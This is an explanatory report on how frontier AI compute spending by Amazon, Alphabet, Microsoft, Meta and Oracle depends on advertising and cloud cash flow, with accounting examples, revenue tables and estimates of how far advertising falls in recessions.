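# How Frontier AI Compute Spending Depends on Advertising Revenue and Hyperscaler Cash Flow

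## Who pays for frontier AI computing, and how the spending is counted

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Training them takes many thousands of specialised chips running at once. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta (which runs Facebook and Instagram) and Oracle own most of these chips and the data centres that house them. The industry calls these companies hyperscalers because they build and run data centres at the largest scale. For years they paid for the chips and data centres out of their profits, chiefly from advertising and cloud computing (renting out computers over the internet). The supply of computing power for AI therefore depends on how much cash these companies generate and how their managers use it.

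### What a training run needs

A training run begins with pre-training, in which chips repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts enormous amounts of text, images and other data. Thousands of chips work on the same model for weeks or months and continually exchange results, so they need very fast connections and usually sit in one data centre or a few linked ones. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a market Nvidia dominates, though Google designs its own chips, called TPUs. The run also needs a lot of electricity and cooling, and engineers to keep it going when chips fail.

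Post-training then refines the model for particular tasks through further rounds of computation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international review of AI safety research, found that capability gains increasingly come from this stage, though more computing power in pre-training still helps. Developers also run many smaller experiments before they commit to a large run. Computing power used for training runs and experiments is called R&D compute. Once a model is on sale, the developer needs more chips to answer its users, and the same chips can often be used for either R&D or answering users.

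### Owners and renters

Google and Meta train mainly in their own data centres. Each company buys the chips and constructs the buildings that its AI lab uses. Meta joined this group recently. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) described Muse Wonder as its first frontier model. Such a lab can train a model before anyone has paid for it, as long as the parent company has the cash or can borrow it.

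OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity from cloud companies. They pay with revenue from customers and money raised from investors, but the cloud company buys the machines first. If OpenAI signs a contract for capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, Microsoft buys servers and counts the purchase as capital spending. OpenAI then pays for the capacity over the following years, and Microsoft books those payments as cloud revenue. The hardware for a rented training run is therefore bought from a hyperscaler's budget, as it is when Google trains its own models.

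Some companies do both. Microsoft (2026) told investors on its July earnings call that its in-house Maia 200 chip was running OpenAI's models as well as Microsoft's own MAI models. Microsoft's stake in Anthropic also added $3.2 billion to its results for that quarter.

### One server in the accounts

To illustrate the accounting terms, suppose a company pays $300,000 in cash today for an AI server it expects to use for six years.

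Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. If a company buys a $300,000 server that it expects to last six years, the whole $300,000 counts as capex in the quarter of purchase. Accountants spread the price over the server's expected life, charging $50,000 against profit in each of the six years, which is called depreciation. The company pays the full $300,000 in the first year and nothing for the server in the next five, although depreciation continues to reduce profit.

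Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates in a period before capital spending, so it excludes the price of the server. Accountants calculate it from profit by adding back depreciation, which involves no cash payment, and adjusting for bills that customers or the company have yet to pay. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus cash capex, so it falls by the full $300,000 in the year the company pays for the server. If the company generated $1 million of operating cash flow that year, its free cash flow is $700,000.

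In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment but recorded only $8.4 billion in depreciation, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Operating income rose 30% in the same quarter. Servers and networking gear, which Alphabet generally expects to last six years, made up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure. If they made up the same share of all its capital spending, one quarter's purchases of this equipment would add roughly $1.4 billion to depreciation every quarter until 2032.

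Alphabet's operating cash flow fell 13%, to $42.3 billion, in the same quarter that its operating income rose, partly because the company was building up inventory. Alphabet now sells complete TPU systems to other firms, and the chips it makes for sale count as inventory. Spending on them reduces operating cash flow and never appears in capex, even though the chips end up doing AI work in customers' data centres.

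Finance leases complicate the count further. In a finance lease, a company takes on an asset for most of its useful life and accounts for it as a purchase on credit, paying little cash at signing. Cash capex excludes these leases, but some companies include them in the total they announce. For the quarter that ended in June 2026, Microsoft announced capex of $41.0 billion. It paid $35.8 billion in cash for property and equipment and took on $5.6 billion in new finance leases, mostly for large data centre sites. The parts do not sum exactly because a company may receive equipment in one quarter and pay for it in another. Microsoft's operating cash flow was $55.4 billion, and subtracting the cash payments gives free cash flow of $19.6 billion.

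An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent. The payments reduce operating cash flow, and the asset does not count as capex. A company can change how a lease is classed by changing its estimate of how long the building will last. Under US accounting rules, one way a lease qualifies as a finance lease is by covering most of the asset's life, which companies commonly take to mean 75% or more. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a data centre expected to last 15 years, but only 60% of one expected to last 25. In July 2026 Microsoft raised its estimate for its data centres from 15 years to 25. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) reported that the change lowered Microsoft's expected capex for 2026 to about $175 billion, although its investment plans were otherwise the same.

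### The funding identity

Every dollar of capex has to come from somewhere, which gives an identity:

**capex = operating cash flow + new debt + new equity + cash drawn down − dividends and buybacks**

New debt is borrowing minus repayments. New equity is money from selling shares, and buybacks are money the company spends repurchasing its own shares. Cash drawn down is the fall in the company's cash reserves, so it is negative when they grow. The identity covers only cash capex, but finance leases can be included by adding their value to both sides, as capex on the left and debt on the right. It also leaves out acquisitions and stakes in other companies, which can be large for a hyperscaler.

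In the third quarter, Alphabet's operating cash flow of $42.3 billion fell $9.1 billion short of its $51.4 billion of capex. The company raised far more than that shortfall by selling $28.7 billion of new notes (a form of debt) and $12.4 billion of new shares, and it bought back no shares. Operating cash flow and the two sales brought in $83.4 billion, which left about $32 billion after capex for dividends, debt repayments, other investments and the cash reserve.

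The identity is true by definition, so it cannot predict what a company will do, but it does limit the possibilities. If operating cash flow is $10 billion below plan, capex must fall by $10 billion unless some mix of the other terms makes up the difference. How managers choose among those terms is an empirical question, and most of the argument about advertising and AI depends on the answer.

### The scale in late 2026

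Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent just over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, up 22% from the second quarter and 84% from a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). That is 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. Capex also exceeded operating cash flow at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta that quarter. These totals exclude Oracle, the smallest of the five hyperscalers.

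The companies also publish guidance, a forecast of their spending for the year, which they raised considerably between January and October. All figures in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October | What the Q3 figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 | Cash purchases and finance leases |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 | Cash purchases |
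| Microsoft | 45.2 | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 | Cash purchases and new finance leases |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 | Cash purchases and principal repaid on finance leases |
| Total | 210.2 | about 640 | 720–740 | |

The last column matters because the total adds four figures that measure slightly different things. Amazon's $220 billion forecast is for cash capex, while its quarterly figure in the table includes leases. Microsoft's cash capex in the third quarter was $39.4 billion, nearly $6 billion below its announced total, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). These differences are too small to alter the finding that spending has nearly doubled in a year, but large enough to distort a close comparison between two companies.

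Companies can miss their spending guidance for reasons unrelated to money. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Under the October forecasts, spending would also jump again by the end of the year. Alphabet had spent $132 billion by September, so it would have to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to reach its forecast range. By the same calculation, Meta would have to spend about $49–59 billion, compared with $34.9 billion in the third quarter. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

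These totals leave out some spending on AI data centres. Meta owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will lease the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. Other investors fund the remaining 80%, about $33 billion, which does not count as Meta's capex. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, which become capex, inventory or running costs only as the goods and services arrive.

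### Total capex, AI capex and the cost of training a model

Total capex, AI capex and training cost are different quantities, and training cost is far smaller than the other two. News reports often present the $210 billion of total capex as spending on AI, and some also treat it as the cost of building frontier models.

Total capex covers every long-lived asset a company buys, so Amazon's includes the warehouses and delivery network of its retail business. Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, or about 65%. Counting only AWS's share of Amazon's capex lowers the four-company total to about $183 billion.

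That is probably a ceiling for AI capex, since cloud companies also buy machines for ordinary websites, databases and business software. None of the four totals separates AI from other spending, and the boundary is blurry. Microsoft, for example, says its customers increasingly build products that use both AI and non-AI equipment. Another approach is to count only computing equipment. Servers and networking were about 65% of Alphabet's technical spending, and short-lived assets, mostly processors, were about three quarters of Microsoft's capex. If AWS and Meta spend in similar proportions, the four companies bought roughly $125–130 billion of computing equipment in the quarter. This estimate includes some ordinary servers and omits the buildings that AI chips need, so the two errors partly offset each other. A fair guess for AI capex is between $125 billion and $183 billion, or 60% to 87%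 of the total, though this range rests on the assumption about AWS and Meta.

Training cost is smaller still, because a training run uses only part of the hardware's life. If a cluster of chips costs $10 billion and lasts six years, a run that occupies the whole cluster for three months uses one twenty-fourth of its life, which comes to about $420 million, plus electricity and staff. For the other 69 months, the cluster can train other models, run experiments or serve customers.

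Real estimates show the same gap. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost about $800 million to buy, while the run itself cost about $40 million in hardware wear and energy. It also found that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, a pace that would take the largest past $1 billion by 2027. Newer runs may well have exceeded that trend, and developers rarely publish what they spend, but even a $5 billion run would equal less than 1% of the four companies' 2026 spending guidance.

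Spending on AI computing is hard to count partly because the same chips train models and serve users. The split varies by company and from month to month, so a company can't classify a server as training equipment when it arrives. Published training costs also cover different things. One may include only the final run, another all the experiments that led up to it, and a third the purchase price of the whole cluster. Adding a developer's costs to a hyperscaler's can also count the same machines twice. If Microsoft buys $10 billion of servers and OpenAI later pays $12 billion to rent them, the total is not $22 billion of computing power, because both payments are for the same servers and Microsoft hopes to recover its money through the rent.

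## How much of the cash comes from advertising and how much from cloud

Advertising supplies almost all of Meta's cash, probably about two thirds of Alphabet's, perhaps a fifth of Amazon's, and a few percent of Microsoft's. Oracle has no advertising business. None of the five companies reports how much cash its advertising generates, so these shares are estimates based on published revenue and profit.

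### What each company reports

Large companies publish results for their main divisions, called segments. The results usually include each segment's operating income, which is its profit after running costs but before interest, tax, and gains or losses on investments. The segments don't always separate advertising from other business.

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet earned $82.0 billion from advertising, or 64% of its $127.6 billion revenue, according to *YouTube ad revenue grows, but slows, during Alphabet's Q3* (Keys, 2026). Search brought in $63.4 billion of that, YouTube $11.2 billion, and ads that Google places on other companies' sites and apps $7.5 billion. Google Cloud brought in $30.7 billion, or 24% of revenue, and earned $11.1 billion of operating income. Alphabet doesn't report advertising profit separately. It includes advertising in its Google Services segment, which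 also had $14.3 billion of revenue from subscriptions, app store fees and devices, and which earned $39.2 billion of operating income. Together the two segments earned $50.3 billion, but Alphabet's total operating income was $40.6 billion because it spent the other $9.7 billion on experimental businesses and company-wide costs, including shared AI research.

Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion in revenue, or 98%, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Meta has two segments: Family of Apps, which includes Facebook and Instagram, and Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that Family of Apps earned $17.1 billion and Reality Labs lost $4.1 billion. A $9.9 billion charge for a settlement with US state attorneys general reduced the quarter's profit. The charge almost certainly falls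 mainly in Family of Apps, since it is more than twice the Reality Labs loss. Without it, Family of Apps would have earned about $27 billion, or 42 cents on each dollar of revenue.

Hsiao (2026), in *Meta's advertising engine keeps pace with its AI build-out*, judged that Meta's advertising was still growing fast enough to support its infrastructure programme. That quarter, however, Meta spent $34.9 billion on capex, slightly more than the $32.8 billion in cash it generated.

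Amazon sells advertising mainly to merchants who want their products to appear higher in its store, and it also runs ads on Prime Video. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%* that these sales came to $19.6 billion, or 9.7% of Amazon's revenue. Growth slowed sharply from the second quarter, mostly because the Prime Day sale moved from July to June in most large countries. The twelve-month total of $78.0 billion avoids that distortion.

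AWS earned 63% of Amazon's operating income on 23% of its sales. It had $17.8 billion of operating income on $46.0 billion of revenue, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). The North American and international segments, which include both the shops and the advertising, earned a combined $10.3 billion on $156 billion of sales (Amazon, 2026).

Microsoft's Azure took in about $33.2 billion in the same quarter, up 48% from a year earlier (王, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*). Microsoft does not publish Azure's profit separately from that of its server software. Its advertising, mostly on the Bing search engine and its news pages, brought in about $14 billion in the year to June 2025, or 5% of revenue. Office subscriptions, Windows and games supply much of the rest.

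Oracle sells database software, business applications and cloud computing. Cloud services brought in about half of its $16.1 billion revenue in the quarter that ended in November 2025. Oracle closed its small advertising business in 2024, so a fall in advertising spending would affect it only indirectly, through cloud customers, some of which are AI developers.

### Estimating advertising's share of the cash

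Revenue shares can mislead because some businesses keep more of each dollar than others. Suppose a company sells $80 of advertising at a 40% operating margin, meaning that 40% of the revenue remains as operating income, and $20 of other products at a 10% margin. It earns $32 from advertising and $2 from the rest, so advertising is 80% of its revenue but 94% of its operating income.

Amazon shows the effect most strongly, because most of its revenue comes from retail, which has thin margins. Google Services had a 41% margin in the third quarter and Meta's apps 42% before the settlement charge, so 30–50% is a reasonable guess for Amazon's advertising. At those margins, advertising would have earned $5.9 billion to $9.8 billion, or 21–35% of Amazon's operating income, from under 10% of its sales. The rest of the retail business would then have a margin of about 3% at best. The advertising still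 depends on the shops, because merchants buy the ads to reach people who are already shopping there.

Profit is still not cash. For Alphabet, an estimate of advertising's share of operating cash flow takes five steps.

1. Start with the operating income of the two main segments: $39.2 billion for Google Services and $11.1 billion for Google Cloud.
2. Separate advertising from the rest of Google Services. Advertising is 85% of the segment's revenue. If everything in the segment earns the same margin, advertising earned about $33 billion. If subscriptions and devices only broke even, it earned the full $39.2 billion.
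3. Add back Alphabet's $8.4 billion of depreciation, since it uses no cash. Dividing it between the segments by revenue gives Google Services 78% of the combined total. Assigning all of it to Cloud, which is the more plausible extreme because cloud computing needs so many servers, gives Google Services 67%.
4. Assume that tax, company-wide costs, employee share awards and changes in unpaid bills fall on each business in proportion, which leaves the percentages unchanged.
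5. Multiply by operating cash flow, which was $42.3 billion.

Advertising supplied an estimated 57–78% of Alphabet's operating cash flow, or $24–33 billion in the quarter. The middle case, which assumes equal margins within Google Services and allocates depreciation in proportion to revenue, gives 66%, or $28 billion.

The fourth step is the weakest. Changes in unpaid bills, inventory and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion of Alphabet's cash in the quarter, as Rijo reported, and were not spread evenly across its businesses. The stock of TPU systems awaiting sale belongs to Cloud, so assigning that cash use to Cloud would raise advertising's share. Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion European fine over its Android phone software, and assigning that to Google Services, where it belongs, would lower advertising's share. The quarter's total operating cash flow was at least typical of the year,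 since the average from January to September was $42.4 billion a quarter.

The estimate for Amazon is rougher. If its advertising earns a 30–50% margin, the $78.0 billion of advertising revenue over twelve months would produce $23–39 billion of profit, or 14–23% of Amazon's $168.3 billion operating cash flow over the same period. The true share is probably a little lower, because the profit is before tax and the cash flow is after it. At the same margins, Microsoft's advertising would provide roughly 3–5% of its operating cash flow, which was about $136 billion in the year to June 2025.

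The table gives the results, in billions of dollars for the third quarter of 2026 unless a cell has another date.

| Company | Advertising revenue | Cloud revenue | Operating income by segment | Advertising's share of operating cash flow (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 82.0 (64% of total) | 30.7 (24%) | Google Services 39.2; Cloud 11.1 | 57–78% |
| Meta | 63.1 (98%) | None | Family of Apps 17.1, after the 9.9 settlement charge; Reality Labs −4.1 | Nearly all |
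| Amazon | 19.6 (10%) | 46.0 (23%) | AWS 17.8; North America 8.7; International 1.6 | 14–23%, over twelve months |
| Microsoft | About 14 in the year to June 2025 (5%) | 33.2 (Azure only) | Azure not published | A few percent |
| Oracle | None | About 8 in the quarter to November 2025 (half) | Cloud alone not published | None |

### Alphabet's move towards cloud, and Meta's lack of one

Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter of 2022 was $69.1 billion, up only 6% from a year earlier, according to RTTNews' *Alphabet Q3 results miss Street view as YouTube ad revenues drop*. Advertising made up about 79% of that revenue, and Google Cloud was losing money. Figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Alphabet (2025).

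| Third quarter of | Advertising, share of revenue | Cloud, share of revenue | Cloud operating income ($ billions) | Cloud's share of the two segments' combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 79% | 10% | −0.7 | None |
| 2024 | 75% | 13% | 1.9 | 6% |
| 2025 | 72% | 15% | 3.6 | 10% |
| 2026 | 64% | 24% | 11.1 | 22% |

Most of the change came in the last year. Cloud's operating income rose by $7.5 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, while Google Services' rose by $5.6 billion. Advertising still grew by 11%, while Cloud doubled.

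Because Google Cloud's margin has reached 36%, advertising's share of Alphabet's revenue is now a fair guide to how much the company depends on advertising. In 2024 advertising was 75% of revenue but about 81% of the combined profit of Google Services and Google Cloud, assuming it earned the average margin for Google Services. On the same assumption, the figures for 2026 were 64% and 66%.

Meta has had no such change. Its second segment, Reality Labs, loses money, and 杨 reported that Meta expects it to lose $18–19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. Advertising revenue has to cover those losses as well as the cost of the data centres.

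Advertising's share of revenue at Alphabet (64%) is about two thirds of its share at Meta (98%), but the two companies' exposure is closer when lost revenue is compared with operating cash flow. A 1% fall in advertising revenue would cost Alphabet $820 million a quarter and Meta $630 million, or 1.9% of operating cash flow at each company. Alphabet would recover some of its loss, because it shares advertising revenue with the sites that carry its ads and pays phone and browser makers to send it searches. Those payments were about a fifth of its advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2025. If they fell in proportion, Alphabet would lose about 1.6% of its operating cash flow, roughly four fifths of Meta's exposure. The gap is smaller on this measure because Alphabet currently turns only 33 cents of each dollar of revenue into operating cash, against Meta's 51.

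Cloud income also protects Alphabet only if it holds up when advertising falls. A recession that made companies cut both marketing and software budgets would reduce that protection.

### How AI raises advertising revenue

Advertising helps pay for AI, but some of Google's and Meta's AI capex is also an investment in advertising, because they use AI models to choose which ads people see.

Both companies sell most ad space through automated auctions that run as a page loads. An advertiser sets what it will pay for a result, such as a sale. The platform's model predicts how likely a particular user is to produce that result, and the platform ranks the ads largely by multiplying the two numbers. Suppose a shoe company will pay $20 per sale and one view in 2,000 leads to a sale. A thousand views are then worth $10. If a better model finds people who buy once in 1,600 views, a thousand views are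 worth $12.50, so the company can bid 25% more per view and still pay $20 per sale.

The platform may not collect that gain. The winner of such an auction typically pays about what it takes to beat the next advertiser, so prices rise only if the better model leads rivals to bid more too. Otherwise the shoe company keeps the difference, although it may respond by spending more.

Recommendation models, which choose the posts and videos in a feed, can raise ad revenue by keeping people in the app longer, which gives the platform more places to show ads.

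Advertising revenue is therefore volume multiplied by price, and both companies publish changes in each. Meta showed 10% more ads in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each, which gives growth of about 25%, close to the 26% it reported. At Google, clicks on ads in Search and its other properties rose 8% and the average price per click rose 4%, according to Alphabet's quarterly filing (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Together these account for the 12% growth in Search revenue.

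These figures confirm the size of the growth but not its cause. Meta attributes much of its progress to AI in its recommendation and advertising systems, and 王 describes better advertising as the main return on Meta's AI spending so far. But a higher average ad price is weak evidence of AI's effect, because prices can also rise when the economy is strong, when more businesses bid, or when more of the ads reach people in richer countries. Higher prices can also coincide with fewer views. On Google's partner sites, the price per thousand views rose 14%, the number of views fell 14%, and revenue grew only 1.4%.

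### What the companies have disclosed about the size of the effect

Meta told investors in July 2025 that a new model for recommending ads had produced roughly 5% more conversions on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, usually a purchase. Google said in May 2025 that advertisers who turned on AI Max, a set of AI features for search ads, typically got 14% more conversions at a similar cost.

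Google's number covers only advertisers who chose to use a product, so it cannot be applied to all of its revenue. Meta's covers whole services and allows a rough calculation. If advertisers responded to 3–5% more conversions by spending 3–5% more, Meta would gain about $8–13 billion a year at the third-quarter rate of revenue. Its capex guidance for 2026 is around $140 billion, which would add about $23 billion a year to depreciation if everything it bought lasted six years. A single improvement of this size could therefore cover roughly a third to a half of that depreciation, and Meta makes several such improvements a year. The estimate is generous because it assumes Meta collects all the value, and some of the extra purchases may have happened without the ad.

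Outsiders cannot check much of what Meta and Google say about AI's contribution to advertising revenue. The proper test is to show one random group of users ads chosen by the old model and another group ads chosen by the new one, then compare sales. Both companies run such experiments constantly but publish only a few results, without the length of the test or the uncertainty in the result. They also don't publish how much of their computing power serves advertising, so outsiders can't calculate the return on that part of their capex. Revenue growth gives a loose upper limit on AI's contribution. Meta's advertising revenue was about $13 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025, and AI can account for more than that only if advertising revenue would otherwise have shrunk.

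Google's results are also evidence that more AI does not simply bring more advertising revenue. In the *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Alphabet's chief executive, Pichai (2026), told investors that people liked AI Mode and AI Overviews and were coming back to Search more. AI Overviews are written summaries above the search results, and AI Mode answers questions in a conversation. Search revenue grew 19% that quarter. By the third quarter, Pichai was crediting AI with the fastest growth in search queries for five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). But Search revenue growth had slowed to 12%, below the 15% that analysts expected (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

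Paid clicks grew 8% in the third quarter, against 11% over the first nine months. One possible explanation is that people who get a full answer from an AI summary have less reason to click on an ad. David Wagner, a fund manager whom Gerut quotes, described investors' fear as "AI cannibalizing the franchise". The slowdown could also reflect a weaker advertising market or a comparison with an unusually strong quarter a year earlier, and the published figures are not enough to separate these causes.

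If a downturn left Meta short of cash, its managers would have a strong case for cutting R&D compute for frontier models before the computers that choose ads. Meta can measure within weeks whether a better ad model raises sales, while the return on training the next Muse model is much less certain. The case would weaken somewhat as advertisers spent less, because a 5% improvement is worth less when total ad revenue is smaller. If Meta's advertising revenue were 15% below plan for a year, the $8–13 billion gain from AI in advertising would fall to roughly $6–11 billion.

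## How far advertising falls in a recession

Advertising spending usually falls by a larger percentage than GDP in a recession. Economists measure this with the advertising elasticity, the percentage change in advertising spending that goes with a 1% change in GDP over the business cycle. Estimates for newspapers, magazines, radio and television average about 1.4 across countries, so when GDP is 1% below its trend, advertising in these media is about 1.4% below its own trend. US estimates that include data from the online era are closer to 2, and some are higher.

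### Why companies cut advertising early

Advertising is easier to cut in a recession than staff or factories, because layoffs cost money and closing a factory takes months, while a marketing manager can cancel next month's campaign cheaply and sales rarely collapse straight away. *The Role of National Culture in Advertising’s Sensitivity to Business Cycles* (Deleersnyder, Dekimpe and colleagues, 2007) gives further reasons why advertising falls. Companies often pay managers for meeting short-term sales targets, so when sales weaken, those managers move money from advertising, which builds a brand slowly, to price promotions, which raise sales quickly. Some advertisers also go bankrupt and fewer new firms open, so the number of advertisers falls as well as the average budget.

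The Institute of Practitioners in Advertising, a trade body, asks UK companies each quarter whether they have raised or cut their marketing budgets. According to AdVantage's *Adspend and the Economy* (2026), cuts outnumbered increases for nine quarters in a row, from late 2007 to the end of 2009. In the second quarter of 2020, the share of companies cutting budgets exceeded the share raising them by 50.7 percentage points, the widest gap in the survey's 25 years. Because the survey counts companies, it measures how widespread cuts are but not how much spending falls.

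Some firms advertise more in a recession. Reckitt Benckiser, which makes household goods, raised its advertising budget by 10% in real terms in 2001, while the other large global advertisers cut theirs by 5%. *Brand Advertising Competition Across Economic Cycles* (Özturan, Deleersnyder and Özsomer, 2024) found that 105 consumer brands in Spain answered rivals' television campaigns more often and more heavily in downturns. That retaliation probably softens the fall in total spending. It is less clear whether the cuts are a mistake, because one study found that advertising worked better in US downturns and another found that it worked slightly worse in British ones.

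### Estimating the elasticity

Advertising grows over the decades for reasons unrelated to recessions, such as the arrival of commercial television, so a simple comparison with GDP would mix long-run growth with the business cycle. Deleersnyder and colleagues separated the two in 37 countries, using up to 25 years of inflation-adjusted spending on magazines, newspapers, radio and television. They took the logarithm of each series and split it into a slowly changing trend and a deviation from that trend, using a standard tool called the Hodrick–Prescott filter. The filter picks the trend that minimises

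**sum of (actual − trend)² + λ × sum of (change in the trend's growth)²**

A small λ lets the trend follow every wiggle in the data, and a very large one forces it into a straight line. They set λ to 10, a common choice for annual data, and let the trend shift in the year commercial television arrived. They then estimated

**advertising's deviation from trend = β × GDP's deviation from trend + error**

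where β is the elasticity. This produced 118 estimates, one for each usable pairing of a country and a medium. Advertising moved in the same direction as the economy in 88% of them, and by a larger percentage in 62%. The average elasticity was 1.39. Magazines (1.70) and newspapers (1.54) were more sensitive than television (1.27), and radio's elasticity was not reliably above 1.

The 37-country average gives Costa Rica, which spent under $250 million on advertising in 2004, about as much weight as the United States, which spent over $145 billion. The US average of 1.91 is probably a better guide for Google and Meta. But the data end in 2004 and leave out internet advertising, which had too short a history to include.

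Kim (2020), in *National Culture and Advertising Sensitivity to Business Cycles*, extended the work to 59 countries and 35 years and included online advertising. He found that advertising was much more sensitive to the economy than earlier research had concluded, and that its sensitivity had grown since online advertising appeared. Traditional spending had itself become more cyclical, and Kim found initial evidence that online spending was more elastic than traditional spending. The two studies disagree on some of the reasons why countries differ. For example, Deleersnyder and colleagues found larger swings in cultures that dislike uncertainty, while Kim found smaller ones. Those explanations look fragile, but both studies found that advertising swings with the economy.

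US data also point to rising sensitivity. Silk and Berndt (2021), in *Aggregate Advertising Expenditure in the U.S. Economy*, estimated that the elasticity with respect to GDP in current prices rose from about 1.4 to 1.9 from the late 1990s. They also separated real growth from inflation. For 1981–2018, their results are roughly

**advertising growth = −5.1% + 2.4 × real GDP growth + 1.3 × inflation**

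Advertising grows by about 2.3% when real growth and inflation are both 2%, but shrinks by about 2.5% when real growth is zero and inflation stays at 2%.

The elasticity with respect to real GDP was about 1.7 on data ending in 2007 and rose to 2.4 when eleven more years were added. The only recession in those years was that of 2008–09, so the increase probably depends heavily on it. Newspapers were also permanently losing advertisers over the same period, and an equation like this can make such a loss look cyclical. The higher figure is therefore weak evidence that online advertising is more cyclical.

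### Whether online advertising is safer

The Economist's *The advertising business is becoming less cyclical—and more concentrated* (2020) argued that advertising was becoming less sensitive to recessions, even though forecasters expected global advertising to fall by about 10% that year because of the pandemic. Online advertising has grown for decades by taking money from print and television, and that growth can hide the effect of a recession. Online advertisers can also track the sales that follow each ad, which gives them a reason to keep spending on profitable ads.

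Being able to measure sales from ads protects ad spending in a recession less than it seems to. Suppose the shoe company in the auction example still pays $20 per sale, but in a recession only one view in 2,500 leads to a sale instead of one in 2,000. A thousand views are now worth $8 to it instead of $10, so it bids 20% less even if it hasn't decided to cut its budget. The measurements are also often imprecise. Silk and Berndt describe 25 randomised trials of online display campaigns in which customers' purchases ordinarily varied so much that the advertisers could not estimate their returns precisely.

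The table compares three downturns. Deleersnyder and colleagues give the 2001 fall in total US advertising, which was the largest since 1938. The online figure for that year comes from the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a US trade body. The figures for 2009 and 2020 are less reliable because they come from an unsigned compilation, *Advertising Spending During Recessions or Downturns*, whose online figures probably cover only the United States.

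| Year | GDP | All advertising | Online advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | US about +1% | US −9.4% | US −12% |
| 2009 | World −0.1%; US −2.5% | World −9.5%; US about −18% | −3.4% |
| 2020 | World −3.3% | World −5.8% | +12% |

Online advertising can shrink in a recession. Around the 2001 recession, US online advertising fell from about $8.1 billion in 2000 to $6.0 billion in 2002, partly because many of the advertisers were internet start-ups that ran out of money.

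In 2009 online advertising fell far less than other advertising, but it had grown 10% the year before. If that growth had continued, spending in 2009 would have been high enough to put the actual figure about 12% below it. If US GDP would otherwise have grown 2.5%, it ended the year about 5% lower than it would have been, which implies an elasticity of roughly 2.5. A market can therefore shrink only slightly, or even grow, and still be very sensitive to the economy. This reconciles much of Kim's finding with The Economist's view. It doesn't support Kim's claim that online spending is more elastic than traditional spending, since traditional media did worse that year, though some of their loss was permanent.

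The 12% growth of 2020 is the best evidence that online advertising is safe in a recession, but the pandemic was an unusual recession because it closed shops and sent people online. MAGNA (2021), then the forecasting arm of the advertising group Interpublic, found that digital media's share of advertising budgets rose from 57% to 64% in one year. It attributed the rise to greater online media use and small businesses adopting digital marketing. A recession caused by a banking crisis or high interest rates would not produce the same shift.

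US online advertising growth slowed in 2022 without a recession. The Interactive Advertising Bureau put growth at about 11%, down from 35% in 2021. A company that had planned on 20% growth and matched the market would have ended the year with almost 8% less revenue than planned.

### What a 3% shortfall in GDP would do

Suppose GDP falls 3% below its trend for a year. Multiplying that 3% by each elasticity gives the percentage shortfall in advertising, and multiplying the shortfall by third-quarter 2026 revenue gives the loss per quarter.

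| Elasticity | Advertising below trend | Alphabet's loss per quarter | Meta's loss per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (37-country average) | 4.2% | $3.4 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 1.9 (US) | 5.7% | $4.7 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 2.4 (US, real GDP, to 2018) | 7.2% | $5.9 billion | $4.5 billion |

Kim's finding on online spending supports the higher rows, but even the highest may be too low for a financial crisis. With GDP down 2.5% and inflation of 1%, Silk and Berndt's equation predicts that US advertising would fall by about 10%, but the compilation shows a fall of about 18% in 2009.

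### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

Forecasters expect no such fall. WPP Media, the media-buying arm of the advertising group WPP, has raised its forecast for 2026 advertising growth twice. Its *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) raised the figure from 7.1% to 8.9%. By December it was 11%, for a total of about $1.3 trillion excluding US political advertising, according to Business Quarter's *Global advertising growth forecast rises to 11%* (2026). WPP Media expects 8.5% growth in 2027, according to Sostav's *WPP Media прогнозирует рост мирового рекламного рынка на 8,5% в 2027 году* (2026).

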